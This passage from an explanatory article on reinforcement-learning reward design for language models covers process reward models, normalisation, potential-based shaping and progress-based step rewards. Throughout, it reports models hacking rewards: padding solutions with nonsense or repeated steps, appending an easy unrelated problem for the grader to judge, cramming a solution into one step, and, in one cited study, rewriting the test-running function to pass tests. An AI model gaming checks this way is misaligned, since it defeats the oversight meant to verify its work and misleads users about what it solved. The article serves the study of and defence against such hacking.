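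### Normalising the scores delayed the collapse

The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to repair the reward by normalising the PRM's scores. Gao and colleagues took the method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. In the process-supervised form of that algorithm, the advantage of token t in solution i is the sum of the normalised PRM scores of its own step and all later steps:

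Aᵢ,ₜ = Σₖ (rᵢ,ₖ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where rᵢ,ₖ is the score of step k in solution i, R is the pool of all step scores in the group, and the sum runs over the steps that end at or after token t.

Suppose a group contains a short correct solution, a long correct one and a flawed one, with twelve steps in total. The step scores have a mean of 0.767 and a standard deviation of 0.189.

| Solution | Step scores | Normalised score per step | Advantage of tokens in the first step |
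|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 2 steps at 0.9 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Long, correct | 6 steps at 0.9 | +0.71 | +4.24 |
| Flawed | 4 steps at 0.5 | −1.41 | −5.66 |

Every step in the two correct solutions is equally good, but training reinforces the opening of the long one three times as strongly. *DeepSeekMath* divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If all steps are equally long, the average advantage per token is still 1.06 in the short solution and 2.47 in the long one.

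Normalisation removes the reward for obvious nonsense, because a step that scores 0.12 is now below average and lowers the advantage of everything before it. But a step such as "Solve", at 0.93, still raises that advantage if the group's average is lower. This may be why the normalised run took longer to fail. It was close to the outcome-only result after two epochs, dropped sharply in the third and ended at 12.36%, about as low as the run with raw scores. Gao and colleagues took only the normalisation from GRPO and kept PPO as the algorithm, so their result doesn't show that process-supervised GRPO would fail in the same way.

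### Dividing by the number of steps

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried two reward designs that divide the sum of step rewards by the number of steps, so that padding would not raise the total. The model exploited both designs, in opposite ways.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem. It had first learned to mark the start and end of each step with tags. The PRM was a 14-billion-parameter language model that wrote a short explanation for each step, judged the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. That verdict replaced a check against the known answer.

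The first design combined the verdict with the average step grade:

R = 0.6 · y + 0.4 · (k / n)

Here y is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps and k is the number the PRM marked correct. If all steps are correct, k / n is 1 regardless of how many there are, so padding does not increase the reward. If some steps are wrong, adding correct steps raises k / n. A solution with 2 wrong steps out of 10 gets 0.32 from the second term, and adding ten trivial correct steps raises this to 0.36. Group normalisation can magnify this small gain. If all 16 attempts get the same verdict and half of them are padded in this way, the difference of 0.04 becomes an advantage of +1 for the padded attempts and −1 for the others.

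The number of steps rose steadily during training. The paper's appendix compares two solutions to the problem of finding the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model used 19 steps after 80 training updates and 39 after 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70. The later one uses separate steps for remarks such as the need to understand the problem, and converts two numbers to base 10 in nine steps instead of two. It also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the PRM marks this step as wrong, one wrong step out of 39 lowers the reward by 0.010, about half as much as it would in the 19-step solution. This reward design had the lowest accuracy of the four that the team compared.

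The second design came from the earlier system RL-Tango. In a solution with K steps, each correct step receives a reward of 1/K and each incorrect step receives −1/K. The algorithm then pools, normalises and sums these rewards as in process-supervised GRPO, and weights the result at 20% and the verdict at 80%. The model learned to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags.

Before normalisation, a fully correct solution earns a total of 1 in any number of steps, so the model gains nothing by using fewer. Normalising the rewards of individual steps creates an incentive to use fewer steps. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step that earns 1 and one with ten steps that earn 0.1 each. The eleven rewards have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.26. After normalisation, the single step gets +3.16 and each of the ten steps gets −0.32. The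 first step of the longer solution has an advantage of −3.16, the sum over all ten steps, so training pushes the model away from a fully correct ten-step solution. According to Rahman and colleagues, the PRM still treated the single block as several steps, but it usually scored the first as correct, which was enough for the block to keep earning reward.

### Wrong grades and correct grades that add up

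These failures have two possible causes. The grader may approve steps that it should reject, or it may grade every step correctly while the policy earns more total reward by producing more graded steps.

One of Rahman's experiments isolates grading errors by using only the PRM's final verdict as the reward. Each attempt received a single reward of 0 or 1, so rewards could not accumulate across steps. The model learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different, easy problem that it could solve, which the PRM judged instead. In one case the model answered 2.5 to a question about walking speed whose correct answer is 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full reward. Within 50 to 100 training updates the reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. With an ORM trained on the same data, training also collapsed, but only after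 about 400 updates. The team stopped this exploit by giving no reward to solutions with more than one answer or with any text after the answer.

The mazes with keys and doors show the effect of accumulation alone, because they have no grader that could make a mistake. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the baseball-card solution with a repeated middle step. The step is as correct the fifth time as the first, so a grader that checks only correctness would be right to approve it. The nonsense steps are a less clear case. The PRM scored them 0.12 to 0.20 in the training run, so it distinguished nonsense from mathematics at least roughly, but because the scale had no negative numbers, the low scores didn't discourage nonsense. High scores for empty instructions are also hard to call mistakes. Under the labeling rule, a step is correct if a model can still reach the answer afterwards,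 and an instruction that adds nothing rarely prevents that. OpenAI's labelers would probably have called such steps neutral.

The most informative comparison comes from Gao and colleagues, who kept the same PRM, with all its errors, and changed only how its scores became rewards. They used two fixes, Clip and Delta, which limit the total reward a solution can collect, and training no longer collapsed. Errors in the PRM were therefore not sufficient to cause the collapse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports a similar conclusion from PURE, a method whose developers identified summing step scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with PRMs. None of these experiments tested the opposite case, which would keep the sum and remove the errors, for example by having a proof checker grade every line of a formal proof.

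The two causes can also reinforce each other. Rahman and colleagues tried Selective Advantage, a design that uses the verdict as the reward but applies it only to steps whose grades agree with it. In a solution with a positive advantage, training reinforces the correct steps and ignores the incorrect ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. The PRM marked few steps as wrong in very long solutions, so almost every step kept its advantage and the selection stopped having any effect. This explains why the design stopped working, but it explains less well why longer solutions earned more reward. They may have earned more because a PRM that misses mistakes in long solutions also gives those solutions a favorable verdict more often.

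Longer solutions alone are not evidence of either cause. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for following a required format. Its solutions steadily grew by hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The extra tokens included checks and alternative approaches that helped it reach the answer. A rising step count is a sign of reward hacking only if accuracy stays flat or falls, or if the added steps are unnecessary.

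### Results in favor of finer rewards

*DeepSeekMath* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with both forms of GRPO, and the process-supervised form achieved higher accuracy on two benchmarks. However, the outcome-supervised form also used a learned reward model instead of checking answers directly. The result is therefore evidence that step scores work better than a learned score for the whole solution, but not that they improve on a reliable outcome reward, which is the comparison in which Gao's PRM failed.

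Rahman and colleagues found that, with format rules in place, a model trained on their PRM's final verdict averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on checked answers. Some of the gaps amount to only a few problems, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, but the lead held when the team averaged 16 attempts per problem. The PRM examined each step before reaching its verdict, and the explanations it wrote seem to have helped. On three of the benchmarks, training with this PRM led to 41.1% accuracy, compared with 34.0% for a PRM that graded the steps without explaining and 33.5% for an ORM.

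The successful method still gave one reward per attempt. The step grades informed the verdict on the attempt but added no reward of their own, so the model could not gain by collecting more of them. Selective Advantage, which uses the grades to decide how to assign credit, did better still, scoring 44.0% on the same three benchmarks. The experiments therefore support using step grades as information more than adding them to the reward.

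Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared all-or-nothing and pro-rata rewards by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model could pass the tests without solving the problem by writing its own version of the function that runs them. The all-or-nothing reward was 3 points if the model passed every test and 0 otherwise, while the pro-rata reward was 3 points multiplied by the fraction of tests it passed.

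Over ten training runs, reward hacking took hold slightly later with pro-rata rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, it was about equally common under both rewards, and the pro-rata models were slightly better at solving problems honestly. Wong and colleagues attribute the small delay to the higher average reward in each group, which makes a successful cheat stand out less. For example, if one of four attempts cheats and the others pass none, half and four fifths of the tests, the cheat's advantage is 1.73 when the others earn nothing and 1.13 when they earn pro-rata rewards.

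This reward depends on how many tests a solution passes, not how many steps it takes. Each problem has a fixed number of tests, so the model can't add more, and a solution can get at most 3 points from them. The experiment is evidence against the idea that partial credit in itself encourages or prevents cheating, but it provides little evidence about step inflation. Partial credit did have one side effect. In two runs, one of them without the loophole, solutions suddenly lengthened until all of them hit the length limit. The team did not see this with the standard all-or-nothing reward. Their explanation is that some partly correct solutions had lower advantages than long, worthless ones, so training promoted the long ones.

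### What laboratories chose

Before 2025, leading developers of language models for math used learned graders in training. Gao and colleagues give two examples, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, which added an ORM's score to the outcome reward, and DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath.

DeepSeek decided against step rewards for reasoning tasks when it trained R1, less than a year after publishing process-supervised GRPO. The *DeepSeek-R1* report says the team chose to "abstain from applying neural reward models" to these tasks, whether the models graded outcomes or steps, because they "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computing and complicated the training process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, describes DeepSeek's early, abandoned attempts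 to use PRMs. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It concluded that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

DeepSeek's "inevitably" is stronger than the evidence from other groups supports, since Rahman's PRM worked well for judging whole solutions once format rules were in place. Its objection is also more about learned graders of any kind than about rewarding steps. The company was similarly cautious with its other reward models. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, it used rewards from a model of human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

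*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) observes that interest in process rewards declined once R1 had achieved such strong results with outcome-only training. In 2026, Yang and colleagues described the typical reward for a language model as zero at every intermediate step, with a single reward at the end. They argue that an outcome reward is harder to exploit because it offers fewer ways to obtain reward, and that each added reward creates another opportunity for reward hacking.

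## Which per-step rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

The slow agent in the maze and the circling bicycle kept every per-step reward they collected. If an agent has to pay such rewards back, it has no reason to collect more of them. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and a step from state s to state s′ earns an extra

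F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor in the agent's return. A move to a higher-scoring state earns reward, and a move back loses it again. The theorem, as Klassen presents it, holds that every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The scores can be anything, even random numbers.

Klassen applies this to the row of states where a bonus of 3 for each forward move made it worthwhile to go back and forth forever. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the agent still gains 3 extra points for moving forward, but now loses 3 extra points for moving back. Going forward and back therefore earns no net bonus, and the agent loses the usual 2 points for making two moves.

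The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

A trajectory with three steps shows how the proof works. It visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and its discounted shaping rewards are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each step subtracts what the step before it added. The sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and the states in between drop out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the calculation for a trajectory of N steps. Let U be the return without shaping, U_Φ the return with it, and Rᵢ the original reward at step i:

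U_Φ = Σ γⁱ [Rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)]

= Σ γⁱRᵢ + Σ γⁱ⁺¹Φ(sᵢ₊₁) − Σ γⁱΦ(sᵢ)

= U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

All sums run from i = 0 to N − 1. The first line adds the shaping reward to each original reward, and the second line splits the total into three sums. The middle sum covers states 1 to N and the last sum covers states 0 to N − 1, so every state from 1 to N − 1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

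Two terms remain, −Φ(s₀) and γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent can't influence the first because it has not acted yet. The second disappears if the final state has a potential of zero or, in a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then lowers the return of every trajectory from the same start state by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The argument works from any state, not just the first. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. It also preserves the differences in value between policies, so a policy that falls half a point short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls half a point short under the original one.

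The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so shaping doesn't fix flaws in the original reward. If an outcome reward credits correct answers that rest on bad reasoning, the shaped reward still does.

### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Their abstract says that any other added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that if F is not potential-based, then for some set of transition rules and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. In a particular task, a reward of another form may still do no harm.

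Suppose each step in an undiscounted maze already gives a reward of −0.1, and a designer adds a further penalty of 1 per step. The penalty is not potential-based, because the added rewards around a loop don't sum to zero. If the maze has only one exit, the shortest path is still best. But suppose one exit worth 10 is 5 steps away and another worth 12 is 10 steps away. The added penalty changes the best policy from going to the far exit, which originally returns 11 against 9.5, to going to the near exit, which now returns 4.5 against 1.

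*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that even if the designer knows which moves are possible, potential-based rewards are still the only additions guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This holds as long as the agent can choose between the possible next states, as it can in a grid world or when a language model chooses its next line. To use any other form safely, the designer needs to know something about the original reward.

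### The two routes with potentials

In the two-route example, let the potential be 2 points for each key in hand and each door opened, reset to 0 at the exit. It is also 0 at the start. Without discounting, the rewards are:

| Route | Shaping rewards before the last step | Shaping reward on the last step | Outcome reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 12 steps | 2 × 2 = 4 | −4 | 10 | 10 |
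| Long, 24 steps | 6 × 2 = 12 | −12 | 10 | 10 |

The reset removes the 8-point bonus for the long route. Without the reset, the returns would be 14 and 22 again, because the original rewards for keys and doors were already differences in potential, and only the reset subtracts them from the return. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which trajectory an agent prefers, even though the agent can't collect it repeatedly.

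However, both routes in the table are now optimal, so an agent that takes 24 steps has no incentive to take fewer. That incentive has to come from the original reward. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards still cancel, and the outcome reward alone gives 3.14 for the short route and 0.89 for the long one. Without a discount, any penalty per step is enough to favor the short route, whereas with the original per-step rewards the penalty had to be more than two thirds of a point.

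Per-step rewards based on a potential leave the best policy unchanged even when the potential measures length. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a model that estimates how much text a language model still has to write, and considers using this estimate as a potential. The per-step rewards would then indicate during writing whether the language model is getting closer to the end, without adding any overall reward for a short result.

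Looping earns nothing extra either, though this is less obvious with a discount. Designers often set the potential to minus the distance from the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still at a potential of −10 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step, which looks like the survival reward in Pacman. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. But walking from there to an exit with a potential of zero earns the same discounted total by any route, plus the outcome reward.

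### The end of an episode

Designers most easily overlook the requirement that the potential be zero in final states. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has an outcome reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has an outcome reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Moving to the first from a neighboring state with a potential of 0 earns a total of 1000γ, including the shaping reward, and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, about 0.1, the agent prefers the first state, which has the lower outcome reward.

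In earlier work, Grześ suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero. This fails because the routes can accumulate different shaping rewards before the last step. In the maze, this would remove the deductions of 4 and 12 and restore the returns of 14 and 22. Instead, the potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the last step takes back all the shaping reward the agent has gained.

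A time limit can end an episode anywhere in the maze. Suppose an agent opens every door on the long route, collects 12 points and then waits for the time limit. If the potential stays at 12 when time runs out, the agent's return is 12, more than the 10 it gets for leaving the maze. If the potential is reset to 0 at the cutoff, its return is 0. The state keeps its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it without ending there.

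Without a time limit or a discount, the waiting agent never reaches a final state, so it keeps the points. The undiscounted theorem therefore assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state. For language models, a maximum length guarantees this, but a solution that is cut off at the maximum length needs the same reset as a finished one.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of the reset: if reaching the goal is the only source of original reward, every trajectory that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. Its method omits the reset to speed up learning, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. The same drawback appears in group normalisation when each attempt is scored by one total. Four failed attempts with 5, 3, 2 and 2 correct steps got different advantages when the step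 rewards were added up, but with potential-based rewards all four advantages are zero. Potential-based rewards can then help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

Some recent work on language models keeps the end term. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned "thinking bonus" as the potential and sets it to zero for the question alone, so the shaping rewards add up to the bonus of the finished response. This total may be a useful reward, but by Grześ's formula it depends on what the model writes, so the cancellation argument does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

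### Potentials that change or score the wrong thing

If the potential comes from a model that is still learning, a state's potential may change between the agent's arrival and its departure. Suppose the agent gains 4 points on arrival because the state's potential is 4, and an update then raises the potential to 6. If the next step deducts 6, the agent has lost 2 points only because the model changed. If the update instead lowers the potential to 1, the next step deducts only 1, and the agent keeps 3 points that should have been deducted.

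In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the guarantee still holds if each step's reward subtracts the score the state had when the agent arrived, in this case 4. The sum then cancels as before. The potential does not have to converge, which they showed with random potentials that kept changing throughout learning.

*Length Value Model* more cautiously recommends a fixed potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential and the policy change together. The two positions are compatible, because a training program that freezes the scoring model while collecting a batch of attempts, and updates it only between batches, meets Devlin and Kudenko's condition. A learned potential also isn't automatically zero at the end of an episode, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes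 that the designer has to set it to zero there.

A PRM scores steps, while a potential scores states, so adding up a PRM's scores is not potential-based shaping, even if the PRM is perfect. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward for actions into potential-based form, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion does not preserve the best policy in general. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the conversion is guaranteed to leave the best choice unchanged only for the first action of a trajectory.

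### Where the benefit comes from

If the shaping rewards cancel, it is not obvious how they can help at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, answered this question for Q-learning. This method keeps a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. After every step it computes an error,

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

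and adds a fraction of that error to Q(s, a). Here r is the reward for the step, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state.

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. For example, if a step goes from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 4, with no original reward, no discount and both tables at zero apart from the added potentials, the first learner's error is (4 − 2) + 0 − 0 = 2 and the second learner's is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2.

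The two learners' Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. So any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values chooses the same way for both learners. This includes the greedy policy and the usual exploration methods.

Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about which states are promising. The guess steers early exploration, and experience gradually corrects it. The best potential for a state is its value under the optimal policy. Parr notes that value iteration then needs only one sweep, because the values left to learn are all zero. Ng and colleagues used estimates of these values as potentials in grid worlds, including one where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the agents learned faster.

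A bad guess at the initial values slows learning. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, initial values that are too high keep that time polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values it has not yet lowered.

The equivalence covers Q-learning and related methods. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it fails for potentials that change, since a table's starting values can't reflect later changes. A language model trained with policy gradients has no such table, but shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the value of an action and the value of its state, so the action's true advantage does not change. If the baseline were exact at every step, shaping would not change the average policy update. Shaping can help when the baseline is inaccurate, as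 it usually is early in training.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only optimal policies, which real training rarely reaches. It doesn't guarantee how fast an agent learns, which mistakes it makes during training, or what policy it ends up with if the algorithm gets stuck.

A method can preserve the best policy and still make it harder for an agent to learn. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, points are very rare, so agents are often trained with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted this reward using several methods that provably preserve the best policy. None of the resulting agents did better than one trained with the unmodified reward, because the conversions interfered with learning.

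Discounting creates a practical problem for such methods. If an agent receives 1 point now, the later deduction that cancels it must grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a deduction made 1,000 steps later must be about 23,000 points. The discounted sum is still exactly zero, but the learning algorithm has to handle a huge negative reward at the end.

In games with several learning agents, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. But a game can have several equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can change which one the agents learn.

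### A running robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared direct and potential-based rewards on a task far more complex than a grid world in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward covered speed, turning and smooth, efficient movement. Three shaping terms scored how upright the torso was, how close the body height was to 0.60 meters, and how regular and symmetrical the leg posture was. One version added these scores to the reward at each step, and another added only the changes in them.

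All versions learned to run within 1,000 training updates. Over ten runs each, the potential-based version learned slightly faster and earned slightly more of the basic reward, but the differences were small. Its results varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping.

The clearest difference was that the potential-based version was much less sensitive to the weights of the shaping rewards. The team varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights, the directly rewarded robots gave up performance on the main task to maximize the shaping reward. Rewarding an upright torso was particularly harmful, since a running body naturally leans and sways. However, the potential-based version followed the height target less closely, running at an average height of 0.639 meters compared with 0.596 for the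 direct version.

The experiment did not quite satisfy the theorem. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so the team set γ to 1 in the shaping reward while the algorithm used 0.99 for everything else. The effect of this mismatch follows from rearranging the terms:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper potential-based shaping, and the remainder is a direct reward at one hundredth of the weight. The robots therefore kept a weak incentive to hold the preferred posture, though it may have been too small to matter. The results show that an approximate version of the theory can make rewards easier to tune, but they provide little evidence that it makes learning much faster.

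### From shaping theory to step scores for language models

Several groups have applied the theory to language models. *PGPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, estimates potentials from groups of attempts and uses the differences between those potentials to assign credit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged, because PGPO changes the advantages instead of adding a reward.

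Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, aim to keep the guarantee. They adapt two methods that turn arbitrary step scores into rewards that preserve the best policy. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) matches every score with an equal deduction elsewhere in the trajectory. In the new version, which assumes no discount, each step earns its score minus the trajectory's average:

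F′ₜ = Fₜ − mean(F)

The adjusted scores always add up to zero. Four steps scored 0.9 each become four zeros. If the model appends ten nonsense steps scored 0.15 each, the good steps get about +0.54 each and the nonsense steps about −0.21 each, which still add up to zero. The trajectory's return therefore equals its outcome reward, so the model gains nothing by padding or, as in the maze, by taking fewer steps.

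This protection depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. The original GRM allowed a deduction only after the score it cancels. Subtracting the mean breaks that rule, because a late step changes the mean and therefore every earlier step's adjusted score. Suppose a model has written four steps scored 0. It can finish with one step scored 1, which earns 0.8 after adjustment, or with twelve such steps, which earn 3 in total. In either case, the first four steps together lose as much as the ending earns, so the trajectory totals zero. But many algorithms, including process-supervised GRPO, credit a step only with the rewards from that point on. They would leave out the earlier losses and favor the longer ending by 2.2 points, enough to outweigh an outcome reward of 1.

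Crediting every step with the full total avoids the problem, but then the step scores cancel and provide no extra signal. Another solution is to deduct all the collected scores on the last step. The remaining reward from any point is then the outcome reward minus the scores already collected, and later steps can't change those scores.

The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes scores only where they would change which solutions are best. It checks whether a trajectory earned the outcome reward, which is the knowledge Jenner's result requires. Suppose the best correct solution has step scores totaling 4 and an outcome reward of 1, for a return of 5. A wrong solution with step scores totaling 8 would beat it, so ADOPS lowers the wrong solution's return to just under 5. A correct solution with step scores totaling 2 would fall behind, so ADOPS raises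 its return from 3 to 5. A wrong solution with step scores totaling 3 keeps its return of 3, so the step scores can still distinguish between failures, which they can't do in GRM's totals.

Forbes and colleagues checked the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 trajectories for 5,750 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each line of reasoning has a label of 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. For each question, they looked for the trajectories with the highest combined return and compared them with the correct ones. The results fall into four groups:

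- true positive: a correct trajectory with the highest return
- false negative: a correct trajectory with a lower return
- true negative: a wrong trajectory with a lower return
- false positive: a wrong trajectory with the highest return

| Reward | True positives | False negatives | True negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 44.6% | 3.2% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 34.2% | 13.5% |
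| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 0.0% |

With the original scores, about 30% of the top-scoring trajectories were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6). The 44.8% of false negatives is less worrying than it looks, because many are probably correct solutions that scored lower than another correct one.

Delta, one of two fixes that Gao and colleagues used to stop their training run from collapsing, leaves only the first step's score in the total. Unlike Φ(s₀), that score depends on an action, because the model writes the first step. Some of Delta's false positives may also come from questions that no attempt answered correctly. The comparison counts a return as the highest only if it is positive. A failed attempt with a good first line still has a positive return under Delta, whereas every failure returns exactly 0 under GRM.

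Forbes and colleagues analyzed existing trajectories and did not train a model on any of these rewards, so they did not test whether a language model would learn more from the adjusted scores than from the outcome reward alone. The zeros for GRM and ADOPS confirm that the totals no longer create an incentive to prefer a wrong answer. This result follows from the formulas, which ensure that correct trajectories rank highest.

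## Is it safer to pay for progress than for good steps?

Potential-based shaping works with any potential, so a designer has to choose one. For a written solution, a natural choice is the probability that it will end in the right answer. The reward for a step is then the change in this probability, so a step earns reward for making progress, not merely for being correct.

### Correctness, level and change

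Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is 0.1 before it writes anything. It then writes five correct steps, and its chance of success after each one is 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The third and fourth steps only restate earlier results. The table shows each step's score if we reward correctness, the chance of success after the step (the level), or how much the step changed that chance (the change).

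| Step | Correctness | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3 (idle) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 (idle) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Total | 5 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Without the idle steps, the totals would be 3, 1.6 and 0.8. Ten more idle steps would add 10 to the first total and 5 to the second, but nothing to the third. The changes always add up to the last level minus the starting level, because the levels in between cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Splitting a step in two therefore doesn't raise their sum either.

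Rewarding levels does not always fail. *ProcessThinker* (2026) scores each step by a level, the fraction of sampled continuations that succeed, and combines these scores with strict format rules. The method improved an 8-billion-parameter model on four video-reasoning benchmarks. According to the paper, however, the reward is noisy and depends on how a solution is split into steps.

The progress credited to a step also depends on its position. If a solution states a useful fact twice, the first statement gets all the credit. *SSVPO* instead measures what each step contributes when the steps appear in different orders. It uses zero-credit steps to shorten solutions and reports up to 18.1% fewer tokens with higher accuracy.

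Progress also does not always match correctness. A valid substitution may make an equation harder to solve, and a flawed argument may bring a model closer to the right answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, and that step rewards should help improve the final result. A reward for progress therefore does not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

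### Process advantage verifiers

The change is an advantage, with the chance of success before the step as the baseline:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of success from the solution so far, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. Both depend on which model finishes the solution. Setlur's team uses a second model, the prover, and trains a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict how much each step changes the prover's chance of success. If π is the policy in training and μ is the prover, the training update weights each step by

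Q_π(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a)

The outcome reward supplies the first term, the PAV supplies the second, and α sets the balance.

Using the policy as its own prover would only have the same effect as a higher learning rate. Suppose the policy's chance of success is 0.5, and two possible next steps would change it to 0.7 or 0.4. With the outcome term alone, the steps' advantages are +0.2 and −0.1. Adding the policy's own advantages with a weight of α = 0.5 makes them +0.3 and −0.15. The average update is 1.5 times as large and points in the same direction.

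A prover that is much too strong or too weak doesn't help either. If it can solve the problem from any starting point, or from none, its chance of success barely changes from step to step. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to use the policy itself as the prover but give it K attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 5% chance of success and another with a 15% chance. For K = 4, the prover's chances are 19% and 48%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 29. For K = 100, both chances are above 99% and the gap nearly disappears.

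In the team's search experiments, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. The search kept several partial solutions and extended the most promising ones. An example in the paper shows why ranking steps only by the chance of success after each one can be misleading. One step lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by the resulting chance alone puts the first step ahead. Adding half the change gives scores of 0.525 and 0.60, so the second step ranks higher. The example uses the same model for both the chance of success and the change.

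Setlur and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with Google's Gemma 2 models. Search with PAVs was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than picking among whole solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, adding PAVs raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone. The smaller model reached the same accuracy as with outcome rewards alone in a sixth of the training updates. Each update took more computing because every step had to be scored, but the team estimated that the whole run still needed less than half as much. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, so the prover doesn't have to be stronger than the policy it helps.

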